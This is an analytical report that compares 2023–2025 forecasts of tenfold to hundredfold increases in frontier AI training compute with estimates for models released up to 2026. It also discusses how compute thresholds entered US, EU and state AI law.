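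The largest sites have grown faster than that since 2024. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. OpenAI's total computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI, while the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. OpenAI therefore holds a growing share of the total and could scale up its training for a time even if chip sales grew more slowly, although only part of the extra capacity goes to training.

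## Who expected a 10-fold to 100-fold jump, and by when?

Most of the well-known forecasts were made between August 2023 and January 2025. Government and scientific reports mostly extended the existing trend, in which training compute grew about fourfold a year. Company leaders expected much faster growth, but they usually expressed it in dollars or spoke of "larger" models, so comparing their forecasts requires converting them into FLOP.

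### The UK government's papers of October 2023

The clearest tenfold forecast is in *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, which the UK Government Office for Science wrote after consulting more than 50 experts. The report says that leading developers were concentrating on scaling up existing systems and that their next models would use "an order of magnitude more compute than current models". The forecast includes no date, FLOP figure or source. If "current models" means GPT-4, the next ones would have used about 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

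The annex also lists four things that could derail this approach:

- Even the leading developers might be unable to get enough compute.
- Scaling laws might flatten, so that extra compute bought less improvement.
- Developers might run out of high-quality training data.
- Customers might adopt AI more slowly than expected, or in smaller numbers.

The last of these matters because the next training run needs funding. The UK government gave no probabilities for any of them.

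The UK government's discussion paper from the same month forecast costs instead of compute, with costs soon reaching hundreds of millions or even billions of pounds. It cites a 2023 study of cost trends by Cottier and an interview in which Amodei predicted models costing billions of dollars, so the government's forecast isn't fully independent of the industry's.

A footnote extends the cost trend to 2030 and gets the arithmetic wrong. It starts from $50 million for GPT-4, triples the cost every year for seven years and arrives at $150 billion. The correct result is

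$50 million × 3^7 = $50 million × 2,187 ≈ $109 billion

Reaching $150 billion would take growth of 3.14-fold a year, so the paper may have used an unrounded rate and printed the rounded one. The starting point makes a bigger difference. Altman's figure of more than $100 million, which the paper also cites, gives at least $219 billion. According to the main text, keeping up the pace past 2030 would mean spending "hundreds of billions of pounds" on one run, but $109 billion was only about £90 billion at the exchange rate of the time.

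On the same trend, a training run would cost £1 billion about three years after one that cost $50 million. The first £1 billion run would then come in 2025, counting from GPT-4's training, or in 2026, counting from the paper's publication.

### Google's compute and Suleyman's hundredfold forecast

Two months before the UK papers, SemiAnalysis published a forecast based on the chips Google was installing. In *Google Gemini Eats The World*, Patel and Nishball (2023) predicted that Google would reach five times GPT-4's pre-training compute by the end of 2023, and saw a clear path to 20 times by the end of 2024. Given GPT-4's estimated compute, those multiples are about 1 × 10^26 and 4 × 10^26 FLOP. The article's chart of Google's growth counted only the new TPU v5 chips, not the TPU v4 chips Google already had.

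This was mainly a forecast of what Google would be able to do. Patel and Nishball left open whether the company would be willing to release such models. They also did not make clear whether "total pre-training FLOPS" meant a single model or several. *AISN #21*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, took it to mean a single model.

The 20-fold figure also appears as 100-fold. Lifeboat Foundation's *Google Gemini Eats The World* reposts the opening paragraphs of the SemiAnalysis page but has "100x" instead of "20x". The newsletter, written before the November 2023 summit, also has 20, so the larger number probably comes from an early draft or a copying error.

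Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who was then running the chatbot start-up Inflection AI, made a bolder forecast in September 2023. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that within 18 months Inflection would be using the compute it had to train models 100 times larger than the current frontier models. Within three years, he said, models would be 1,000 times larger.

If "larger" refers to compute and the baseline is GPT-4, Inflection could not have done this. It had announced a cluster of 22,000 H100s. At the speed Meta later achieved with Llama 3.1 405B, those chips running nonstop for 18 months would perform about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, or 20 times GPT-4's total. Using 8-bit arithmetic might have doubled that. Suleyman may have had a smaller baseline in mind, but when the interviewer later described the plan as a run "10x or 100x larger" than GPT-4's, he didn't object.

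His thousandfold forecast also conflicts with his view, in the same interview, that a $10 billion training run was at least five years away because he couldn't see how anyone would fit that much training into six months. A run with 1,000 times GPT-4's compute would have cost about $10 billion in 2026 by the amortised method, or $20 billion at rental prices, even after four years of hardware improvement at 1.4-fold a year.

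### Amodei's billion-dollar runs

Amodei forecast training costs at least four times in 14 months. The earliest of these forecasts is in Amodei and Midha's *Improving AI* (2023), the transcript of a conversation with a venture capitalist. He gave another to the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein in April 2024, as The Decoder reported. In June he spoke to the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund. NBIM's *Dario Amodei CEO of Anthropic* introduces that episode, and Tom's Hardware covered it. In November he spoke to the podcaster Lex Fridman, in an interview that Marketing AI Institute summarised.

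| Date | Cost of current models | When runs reach about $1 billion | When runs reach $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | About $100 million, within a factor of 2 | 2024, at several companies | Perhaps 2025 |
| April 2024 | About $100 million, within a factor of 2 or 3 | Models already in training, for release in late 2024 or early 2025 | 2025 or 2026 ($5–10 billion) |
| June 2024 | About $100 million | Models already in training | 2025, 2026 or perhaps 2027 ($10 billion or even $100 billion) |
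| November 2024 | About $1 billion | Already reached | Perhaps 2026 |

The expected date of the first billion-dollar run hardly changed, while that of the $10 billion run became about a year later. It is hard to say more because Amodei didn't specify whether he meant the cost of a final run, a development programme or a cluster.

His 2023 forecast also implies more than a hundredfold increase in compute. He described the rise from $100 million to $10 billion as a "factor of 100" and said faster chips and lower-precision arithmetic would increase compute further. With hardware improving 1.4-fold a year, 100 times the money would buy about 200 times the compute after two years, or about 4 × 10^27 FLOP in 2025.

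Tom's Hardware reasoned that if models became ten times more powerful each year, the hardware to train them would have to become at least ten times more powerful too. This reasoning equates capability with compute and leaves out algorithmic progress.

Economists soon adopted similar numbers. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) predicted that frontier models would soon cost more than $1 billion and described trillion-dollar runs as possible by the end of the decade. Its growth rate, close to a tripling of spending each year, is nearly the same as the UK government's. Tripling each year from $1 billion in 2024 gives $729 billion in 2030, which is almost seven times the corrected UK figure entirely because the starting cost is higher.

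Company leaders had reasons to make high forecasts. The UK government's annex warned that competition for investors and users was "highly likely to influence" what industry figures said, in public and in private. It also noted that company insiders might know more than outsiders about the next generation of models. Both points apply to Amodei and Suleyman, who knew their own plans and needed a lot of money to carry them out.

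### The international scientific reports

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (May 2024) projected that, if recent trends continued, developers would train some models with 40 to 100 times more compute by the end of 2026. It also projected that training methods would become 3 to 20 times more efficient. Multiplying the two ranges gives 120 to 2,000 times the effective compute. The governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned the report, and 75 experts contributed to it.

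The report uses two different baselines for the 40-fold to 100-fold increase. The summary compares future models with the most compute-intensive ones "published in 2023", while a later chapter compares them with those "currently published", meaning by May 2024. The report puts growth in training compute at about fourfold a year. At that rate, compute would grow 64-fold from the end of 2023 to the end of 2026, but only 38-fold from May 2024 to the same date, just below the bottom of the range. Reaching 100-fold from the end of 2023 would take growth of 4.6-fold a year, close to the rates Epoch AI has measured.

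The full *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, projected roughly 100 times more training compute by the end of 2026, the top of the range, and 10,000 times more by 2030. Its baseline also varies, from "2023's most compute-intensive models" in the summary to GPT-4 in the body of the chapter. Stanford HAI puts Google's Gemini Ultra, announced in December 2023, at 2.4 times GPT-4's compute, so a 100-fold increase would reach about 2 × 10^27 FLOP starting from GPT-4, or 5 × 10^27 starting from Gemini Ultra.

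Both reports attached conditions. The interim report listed data, chips, capital and local energy supply as possible bottlenecks, whereas the UK list included neither capital nor energy. The interim report also noted that large technology companies had enough cash to scale up the latest training runs by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The 2025 report questioned whether the economic returns would justify the expense.

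A year later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged that progress had largely followed the trajectories in the 2025 report. It cited more capable models and hundreds of billions of dollars in announced data-centre investment, neither of which directly measures training compute.

### Why both ten and a hundred?

The table converts the main forecasts into FLOP, using GPT-4 as the baseline throughout.

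| Forecast | Date made | Increase over GPT-4 | Deadline | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Nishball, for Google | August 2023 | 5-fold, then 20-fold | End of 2023, end of 2024 | 1 × 10^26, 4 × 10^26 |
| Suleyman, for Inflection | September 2023 | 100-fold | March 2025 | 2 × 10^27 |
| Suleyman, for the industry | September 2023 | 1,000-fold | September 2026 | 2 × 10^28 |
| Amodei, converted from dollars | September 2023 | About 14-fold, then up to 200-fold | 2024, 2025 | 3 × 10^26, 4 × 10^27 |
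| UK government | October 2023 | 10-fold | "Next" models | 2 × 10^26 |
| *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* | May 2024 | 40- to 100-fold | End of 2026 | 0.8–2 × 10^27 |
| *International AI Safety Report* | January 2025 | 100-fold | End of 2026 | 2 × 10^27 |

A tenfold and a hundredfold forecast can both follow from the same trend. If training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, it rises tenfold in 1.6 years and a hundredfold in 3.2. The UK government was describing the next models, perhaps a year or two away, while the international reports gave forecasts for the end of 2026.

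Tenfold is also a practical step. Each increase in scale brings new engineering problems, such as keeping more chips working together. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described about tenfold as a sensible increase between generations.

*AISN #21* put the increase in training compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4, a full generation of GPT models, at 100 times (Epoch AI's estimates give 67) and used it to judge the forecast for Google. The UK government's discussion paper illustrated the improvement between the two models with a request to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. GPT-3's answer put the eggs on the book and the bottle on top of them, with no suggestion for keeping the eggs in place. GPT-4's answer began by arranging the eggs on the book in a three-by-three square. A reader who heard "a hundred times more compute" in 2023 could reasonably imagine another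 improvement of that size.

The company leaders forecast much faster growth than the trend. A hundredfold increase in 18 months is growth of about 22-fold a year, and a thousandfold increase in three years is tenfold a year. Amodei expected spending alone to grow about tenfold a year, whereas Cottier and colleagues had measured growth of 2.4-fold a year. Growth as fast as the leaders forecast was possible for a year or two if companies diverted a much larger share of the world's chips to single training runs, but it couldn't have lasted.

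### Which capabilities did the forecasters expect?

The UK government's annex called it "almost certain" that frontier models would become more capable over the next few years, provided developers could still get data, compute, money and skilled staff. Some of the experts it consulted expected models to:

- handle more types of data, such as images and sound
- adapt to individual users
- write longer structured texts
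- solve harder mathematics problems
- analyse and chart data
- work in languages with little training text.

It gave no dates for these, and said it was unclear which capabilities would arrive and when. It listed better memory, planning, accuracy and autonomy as things future systems would need to be more generally capable, but didn't claim that ten times the compute would supply them. Some experts thought more compute and data would be enough with existing designs, while others thought progress would require significant technical advances.

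This caution reflects the limits of scaling laws. Average scores across many tests tend to improve as next-word prediction improves, but individual abilities are much harder to forecast. Both international reports give the example of adding large numbers, which language models could do when prompted to work step by step, but only above a certain size. The UK government also declined to predict specific new abilities in its discussion paper.

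Researchers disagree about how sudden such jumps are. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* cites work showing that some of them look gradual when scored differently. If a test gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit, a model can improve for a long time while its score stays at zero. Partial credit would reveal the progress and might make the ability easier to forecast.

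The international reports gave specific forecasts for compute but left its effects on capabilities almost completely open. Both said that capabilities could advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, and that experts held each of these views. The *International AI Safety Report* added that it was unclear how a hundredfold increase in compute would translate into improved capabilities. Nearly any outcome would fit those statements, so only the compute forecasts can be meaningfully checked.

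Company leaders were less guarded. Amodei expected "a huge increase in capabilities" if the scaling laws held. Suleyman thought it plausible that within two years an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million by running an online business, with a human handling steps such as registering the company and managing the bank account. He did not think a training run 100 times the size of GPT-4's would be dangerous in itself, because the resulting chatbot would be unable to set its own goals and act on them.

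### How the forecasts entered law

Policymakers who expected much larger models could write rules for them in advance. On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, President Biden signed an executive order requiring companies to report to the US government their plans for training models with more than 10^26 operations, along with the results of safety tests. This threshold was about five times GPT-4's estimated compute, so it probably covered no existing model. A model trained with ten times GPT-4's compute would have been at about twice the threshold.

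The order set a separate threshold for computing clusters with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, was only 10^23 operations, because the drafters worried about biological weapons. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The EU set a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so it covered models of GPT-4's class from the start. A model with a hundred times GPT-4's compute would use 200 times the threshold. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold has capabilities that could pose a systemic risk. Its developer must assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in this category, and the European Commission can add models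 below the threshold or change the threshold.

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train at the market price of cloud computing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous.

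At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, so the cost test would have made little difference at first. But with hardware improving 1.4-fold a year, the same compute would cost less than $100 million after about a year. The cost test would then have been the stricter one and kept the law focused on companies with large budgets as compute became cheaper.

The method of estimating cost would also have mattered. GPT-4 cost $63–78 million at rental prices, which is under the cost threshold, but Altman's figure is over it. GPT-4 would have fallen short of the compute threshold either way. California specified cloud prices, which avoided an argument about how to count salaries, experiments and depreciation.

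New York's legislature used the same pair of tests in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025. The bill also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their own training compute cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, a California law from three months earlier. SB 53 keeps the 10^26 threshold, but its second test is the developer's revenue instead of the model's cost.

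| Measure | Compute line | Compared with GPT-4 | Money test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26 | 5 times | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | Half | None | Duties began in August 2025 |
| California SB 1047, 2024 | 10^26 | 5 times | Training cost over $100 million | Vetoed |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 10^26 | 5 times | Training cost over $100 million | Signed with amendments |
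| California SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 | 5 times | Extra duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Took effect in January 2026 |

### How many models have crossed the lines?

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok-3 as the first model to cross the American threshold of 10^26. It was released in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order. Epoch AI's central estimate for Claude Opus 4, released that May, is also above the threshold, although its range extends well below it. The hardware evidence puts GPT-4.5 above the threshold, but the figure on Epoch AI's list is below it. A regulator relying on outside estimates couldn't have said with confidence whether the order would have applied to Claude Opus 4 or GPT-4.5.

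Epoch AI projected in May 2025 that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. Its 2027 estimate ranges from about 10 models in a conservative scenario to about 80 in an aggressive one. The projections cover publicly announced models and count each new training run once, so DeepSeek-V3 and the R1 model built on it count as one. A law that treated every released version as a separate model would cover more.

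By mid-2025, 33 models had already passed the lower EU threshold. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to deal with a rapidly growing number of models or keep raising their thresholds.

### Is compute a good basis for regulation?

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued for thresholds based on compute because it is correlated with capability and therefore with risk. They added that compute is easy to measure, can be calculated before training begins and is hard to reduce without making the model worse. Outsiders can also check it to some extent, and because using more compute costs more, a high threshold spares small developers. But they wanted regulators to use compute only as a first filter, to decide which models to examine more closely, and then to base the required safety measures on tests of what each model can do.

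Sara Hooker, an AI researcher and an expert reviewer of the UK government's discussion paper, was much more critical. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small recent models outperform much larger ones from a year or two earlier. Developers can also improve a finished model with better prompts, tools or more computation while it answers, and a threshold for training compute misses most of that. She thought fixed thresholds like those in the US order and the AI Act would probably fail to reduce risk, and recommended adjusting thresholds as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk.

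Later evidence supports much of her criticism. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so both it and R1 fall well below the EU's threshold, although R1 was among the strongest reasoning models of early 2025. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a review of 16 ways to improve a model after pre-training, which generally used less than 1% of the pre-training compute and improved performance about as much as a fivefold increase in that compute would have.

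Algorithmic progress makes a fixed compute threshold less useful each year. The same report estimates that pre-training becomes about three times more efficient annually. At that rate, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 would match one that needed 9 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023. Increasingly capable models can therefore stay below the threshold, even as the number of models above it grows.

Heim and Koessler's filter can err toward catching too many models because later tests can clear the harmless ones, but a dangerous model that it misses never reaches those tests. Raising the threshold to keep the number of regulated models manageable would make missing a dangerous model more likely, unless regulators also had another way to select models, such as test results or the number of users.

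## Did the expected jump happen?

The tenfold jump came in February 2025, close to the date implied by the long-run trend. No published estimate yet shows a hundredfold jump. As of December 2026, the largest run in Epoch AI's public summary is still Grok 4, a 2025 model trained with about 24 times GPT-4's compute. One outside estimate for a 2026 model is about 60 times GPT-4's compute. Hardware for a hundredfold run now exists, but developers don't disclose enough to show whether anyone has done one.

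### Two years at GPT-4's scale

The table takes GPT-4 as 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Most of the figures come from Epoch AI's list of large models.

| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1 |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.8 |
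| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.8 |
| Grok 2 | August 2024 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 1.4 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3–4.6 × 10^26 | 14–22 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 1.2–5.6 × 10^26 | 6–27 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 0.5–2 × 10^26 | 2–10 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 24 |

On these estimates, no model from 2023 or 2024 used more than 2.4 times GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI pointed out in early 2025 that GPT-4 had used ten times as much compute as earlier models, so other developers spent much of this period catching up. Spending had also stalled for a while after GPT-3.

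The GPT-4o figure is uncertain because Epoch AI inferred it from test scores. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov estimates about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly nine times GPT-4's training compute, from the hardware available in late 2023 and very early 2024. If that is right, OpenAI had made most of a tenfold jump by May 2024, largely unnoticed. But OpenAI may not have used all the compute that hardware could provide, so Epoch AI's lower figure seems safer.

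### The first tenfold step

Estimates of Grok 3's training compute range from 3 × 10^26 to 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. This fits what xAI said on its launch livestream, which Epoch AI interprets as 10 to 15 times Grok 2's 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, or 3 × 10^26 to 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Grok 3 came out 23 months after GPT-4 and used 14 to 22 times as much training compute. That is growth of 4.0- to 5.0-fold a year, which matches the long-run trend. The two flat years and the sudden jump average out, so the "delay" people discussed in 2024 was mostly relative to what company leaders had promised.

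For GPT-4.5, the hardware evidence gives 6 to 27 times GPT-4, with a middle value of about 12. (The figure on Epoch AI's list, which comes from test scores, is only 3.)

The estimate that Grok 4 used 24 times GPT-4's training compute may be a little high. To perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP in the 246 million H100-hours that Epoch AI estimates, each chip would have to average 565 trillion FLOP/s, or 57% of its 16-bit peak. Meta reached 41%. At that rate, the same chip-hours would give 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 17 times GPT-4's compute, though xAI could have made up the difference by using 8-bit arithmetic. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) mentions suggestions that xAI had completed a run of 10^27 FLOP but calls the claim dubious.

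The largest models were often not the best ones. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Compute barely grew among the leading products, even though the largest runs continued the trend.

### Why GPT-5 was a step down

Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had increased training compute roughly a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT model, and another such step would have put GPT-5 above 10^27 FLOP. Many people expected an increase of about that size. *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says its writer had expected GPT-5 to feel like as big a jump as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

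Epoch AI's explanation starts with reinforcement learning. Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then developers found ways to use reinforcement learning to train models to reason, and tripling the small post-training budget became at least as useful as tripling the large pre-training budget. Epoch AI estimates, roughly and from limited data, that the new methods could reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute.

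It illustrates this with round numbers. Suppose a model like GPT-4.5 costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, a model with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training would perform about as well, so the total cost would fall from $202 million to $22 million.

This shows why OpenAI could use less compute, but it could also have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5 and had a stronger model still. Epoch AI gives three reasons why it probably didn't:

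- A larger model takes more time and compute to make the many attempts that reinforcement learning requires.
- The methods were new, so scaling them up took many experiments, which also cost more on a large model.
- OpenAI would have needed more high-quality tasks to train on, and these take time to design and collect.

OpenAI was short of time because Anthropic's models were consistently better at coding, and some people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5. A smaller model also costs less to run for users, but Epoch AI thinks this reason mattered less because OpenAI could have trained a large model and distilled it into a small one.

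The conclusion depends partly on how much compute GPT-4o took, since SemiAnalysis identifies it as the base of the GPT-5 series. If GPT-4o took 1.8 times GPT-4's compute and reinforcement learning then doubled the total, GPT-5 would have taken 3.6 times GPT-4's compute, which is below the hardware range for GPT-4.5. With Nesov's higher figure for GPT-4o, GPT-5 would start at nearly nine times GPT-4's compute, and it would be hard to tell whether GPT-5 or GPT-4.5 took more.

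Epoch AI didn't expect the drop in training compute to last. It cites an estimate that developers were increasing reinforcement learning compute tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pre-training compute, reinforcement learning would match pre-training after two tenfold increases, which would take eight months. A third would multiply total training compute by 5.5, and developers could no longer get gains for little extra compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

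### The largest run of 2026

That prediction was almost certainly right. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, calling it "the first run that we’ve trained on more than 100,000 GPUs". OpenAI is thought to have trained GPT-4.5 on NVIDIA's H100s. GPT-6 Astra used more chips, and they were NVIDIA's newer Blackwells, which are each about 2.5 times as fast.

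Huang's post about the model was ambiguous. He wrote "100K+" next to the name of a rack that holds 72 GPUs, and PC Gamer took him to mean 100,000 racks. The Next Web (2026) calculated that this would be 7.2 million GPUs, far more than any training cluster ever described. It would also be several times OpenAI's total computing power, so Brockman's version must be right.

A chip count narrows the range of possible training compute but doesn't determine it. Nesov puts Blackwell's speed at 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s per die for 4-bit numbers. A GPU has two dies, and its speed halves each time the length of the numbers doubles, so the 16-bit speed is about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s per GPU. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 GPUs do 10^20 FLOP/s. The table shows the total compute at that rate for the shortest and longest runs that Epoch AI considered for GPT-4.5.

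| Number format | 90-day run | 165-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 0.8 × 10^27 FLOP (37 times GPT-4) | 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP (68 times) |
| 8-bit | 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP (74 times) | 2.9 × 10^27 FLOP (136 times) |

This assumes that every chip worked on the model for the whole run, and that reinforcement learning used the chips as efficiently as pre-training, which it usually doesn't. The true figure is therefore more likely to be in the lower half of the range. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits large investments in both kinds of training.

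Nesov's estimate for the largest models of 2026 is 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, or 62 times GPT-4. According to the discussion under the post, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 "probably" used this much compute, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 possibly did too. Nesov derived the estimate from the hardware that companies were likely to have, and neither company has confirmed it. One guess in the same discussion is that Mythos 5 took no more than four times the pre-training compute of Claude Opus 4. With Epoch AI's range for Opus 4, that would put Mythos 5 at no more than 2 to 8 × 10^26 FLOP, well below Nesov's estimate. If the guess is right, either Opus 4 was larger than Epoch AI estimated or Mythos 5 is smaller than Nesov's figure.

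Epoch AI's summary still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The page links to survey data from July 2026, so Epoch AI has edited it since Grok 4 came out, but may not have updated that line. "Largest known" covers only runs with a usable compute estimate, and Epoch AI may not have had one for the newest models.

Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra are the two candidates for the most training compute. The estimate for Grok 4 is firmer, at 24 times GPT-4's compute. GPT-6 Astra probably used more, at around 40 to 70 times GPT-4's if OpenAI used 16-bit arithmetic and higher if it used 8-bit.

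### Which compute forecasts were right?

A forecast was early if the predicted increase came after the deadline or seems likely to come soon after it. It was wrong if it missed by so much that no reasonable correction to the estimates could make it right.

Suleyman's first forecast was wrong. He predicted that Inflection would train models 100 times larger than the 2023 frontier by March 2025, but the largest run it reported used 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, about half of GPT-4's total. Suleyman left for Microsoft a year before the deadline. No other company reached that scale in time either, since Grok 3 used only 14 to 22 times as much training compute as GPT-4.

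Suleyman's forecast of a thousandfold increase by September 2026 also failed, and even a secret training run could not have reached it. A thousand times GPT-4's compute is 2.1 × 10^28 FLOP. OpenAI's entire stock of chips, equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, would need almost a year to do that at the speed per chip Meta achieved with Llama 3.1 405B. Nesov projects a run of about this size for 2028. If that happens, Suleyman will have been about two years too early, which is a large error for a three-year forecast.

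Amodei's 2023 forecast, converted into compute, was an increase of about 14-fold in 2024 and up to 200-fold in 2025. Grok 3 reached the 2024 level less than two months late. Grok 4, the largest known training run of 2025, used about one-eighth of the compute at the top of the forecast for that year.

Patel and Nishball's forecast for Google is harder to score. If they meant single models, they predicted 5 times GPT-4's training compute and Gemini Ultra reached 2.4 times, a miss about as large as the possible error in the estimates. No Google model is known to have reached 20 times by the end of 2024. But Epoch AI gives no compute figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the forecast was mainly about what Google's chips could do, which can't be determined from published models.

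The UK government was about right on the size of the next increase in training compute. It gave no date, so whether its forecast was too early depends on how "next" is interpreted. The next models released were GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Ultra and Claude 3 Opus, and none came close to a tenfold increase. The first model to reach one appeared 16 months after the forecast.

#### The forecasts for the end of 2026

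The interim international report's deadline is 31 December 2026. Its 40- to 100-fold increase means different amounts of compute depending on the starting point:

| Starting point | 40 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25 FLOP) | 0.8 × 10^27 | 2.1 × 10^27 |
| Gemini Ultra (5.0 × 10^25 FLOP) | 2.0 × 10^27 | 5.0 × 10^27 |

The summary's wording, "published in 2023", suggests Gemini Ultra as the baseline. On that baseline, the forecast has probably failed, though not by much, because GPT-6 Astra could have reached the threshold of 2.0 × 10^27 FLOP only with 8-bit arithmetic and a run of nearly four months. If the baseline is GPT-4, the forecast has probably succeeded, because both Nesov's estimate and most of the range for Astra are above the threshold of 0.8 × 10^27 FLOP.

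The January 2025 report kept only the top of the range, a hundredfold increase. That increase over Gemini Ultra looks infeasible, since Astra's cluster would have needed more than nine months to supply that much compute, even at 8-bit precision. A hundredfold increase over GPT-4 is possible but unproven. If the true increase is 62-fold, the forecast was about four months too early at the usual growth rate.

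Both reports predicted what developers would train, so an unreleased model would count, and one may exist. Anthropic uses an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Epoch AI estimates has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. At Meta's speed per H100, training on the whole site for 100 days would use 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP, or 115 times GPT-4's training compute. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic has ever used the whole site to train one model.

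Better databases won't settle whether the expected jump happened unless AI companies disclose more about their training runs. Epoch AI's tenfold margin of error applies to estimates based on a detailed leak or the size of a data centre, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*. A model estimated at 10^27 FLOP could therefore have used anywhere from 5 to nearly 500 times GPT-4's training compute, which would fit every forecast in this section except Suleyman's thousandfold one. For Astra, knowing how long the run lasted and which number format OpenAI used would settle most of the question.

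| Forecast | Deadline | Best evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 5-fold then 20-fold | End of 2023, end of 2024 | Gemini Ultra at 2.4 times | Missed for known models; no verdict on capacity |
| Suleyman, 100-fold at Inflection | March 2025 | Half of GPT-4 | Wrong |
| Suleyman, 1,000-fold | September 2026 | 24 times known, perhaps 40–140 | Wrong |
| Amodei, about 14-fold | 2024 | 14–22 times in February 2025 | Early by weeks |
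| Amodei, up to 200-fold | 2025 | 24 times | Wrong |
| UK government, 10-fold | "Next" models | 14–22 times in February 2025 | Right on size, vague on timing |
| Interim international report, 40- to 100-fold | End of 2026 | 24 times known, perhaps 40–140 | Probably right from GPT-4, probably early from Gemini Ultra |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 100-fold | End of 2026 | Same | No verdict from GPT-4, early from Gemini Ultra |

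### Did the billion-dollar runs arrive?

Amodei didn't define cost, so his forecasts have to be scored three times.

He expected billion-dollar models by early 2025. If he meant the cost of the final training run, his prediction was too early, since GPT-4.5 cost about $390 million and Grok 4 about $490 million.

If he meant the cost of the cluster instead, the billion-dollar forecast came true on time, since GPT-4.5's cluster would have cost $1–4 billion to buy. By this definition, $10 billion in 2026 is plausible too. The racks that OpenAI used for Astra need 140 kilowatts for 72 GPUs, according to Nesov, so 100,000 GPUs need at least 194 megawatts. That much capacity would cost about $7 billion at Epoch AI's price of $38 billion per gigawatt. The New Carlisle site cost about $35 billion, though it may not have served as a single training cluster.

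Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a cluster costs about ten times as much as one training run on it. By that rule, Astra's final run would cost around $700 million, which is short of the first milestone.

Development cost is in between. Applying the usual multiplier of 1.2 to 4 for experiments and failed attempts puts the compute cost of developing GPT-4.5 at $0.5–1.6 billion, excluding staff. Using OpenAI's 2024 multiplier of about ten would put it at nearly $4 billion. By this definition too, the first billion-dollar model probably arrived on time. Nobody outside the companies can say whether any one model has cost $10 billion to develop, because the same research supports several models.

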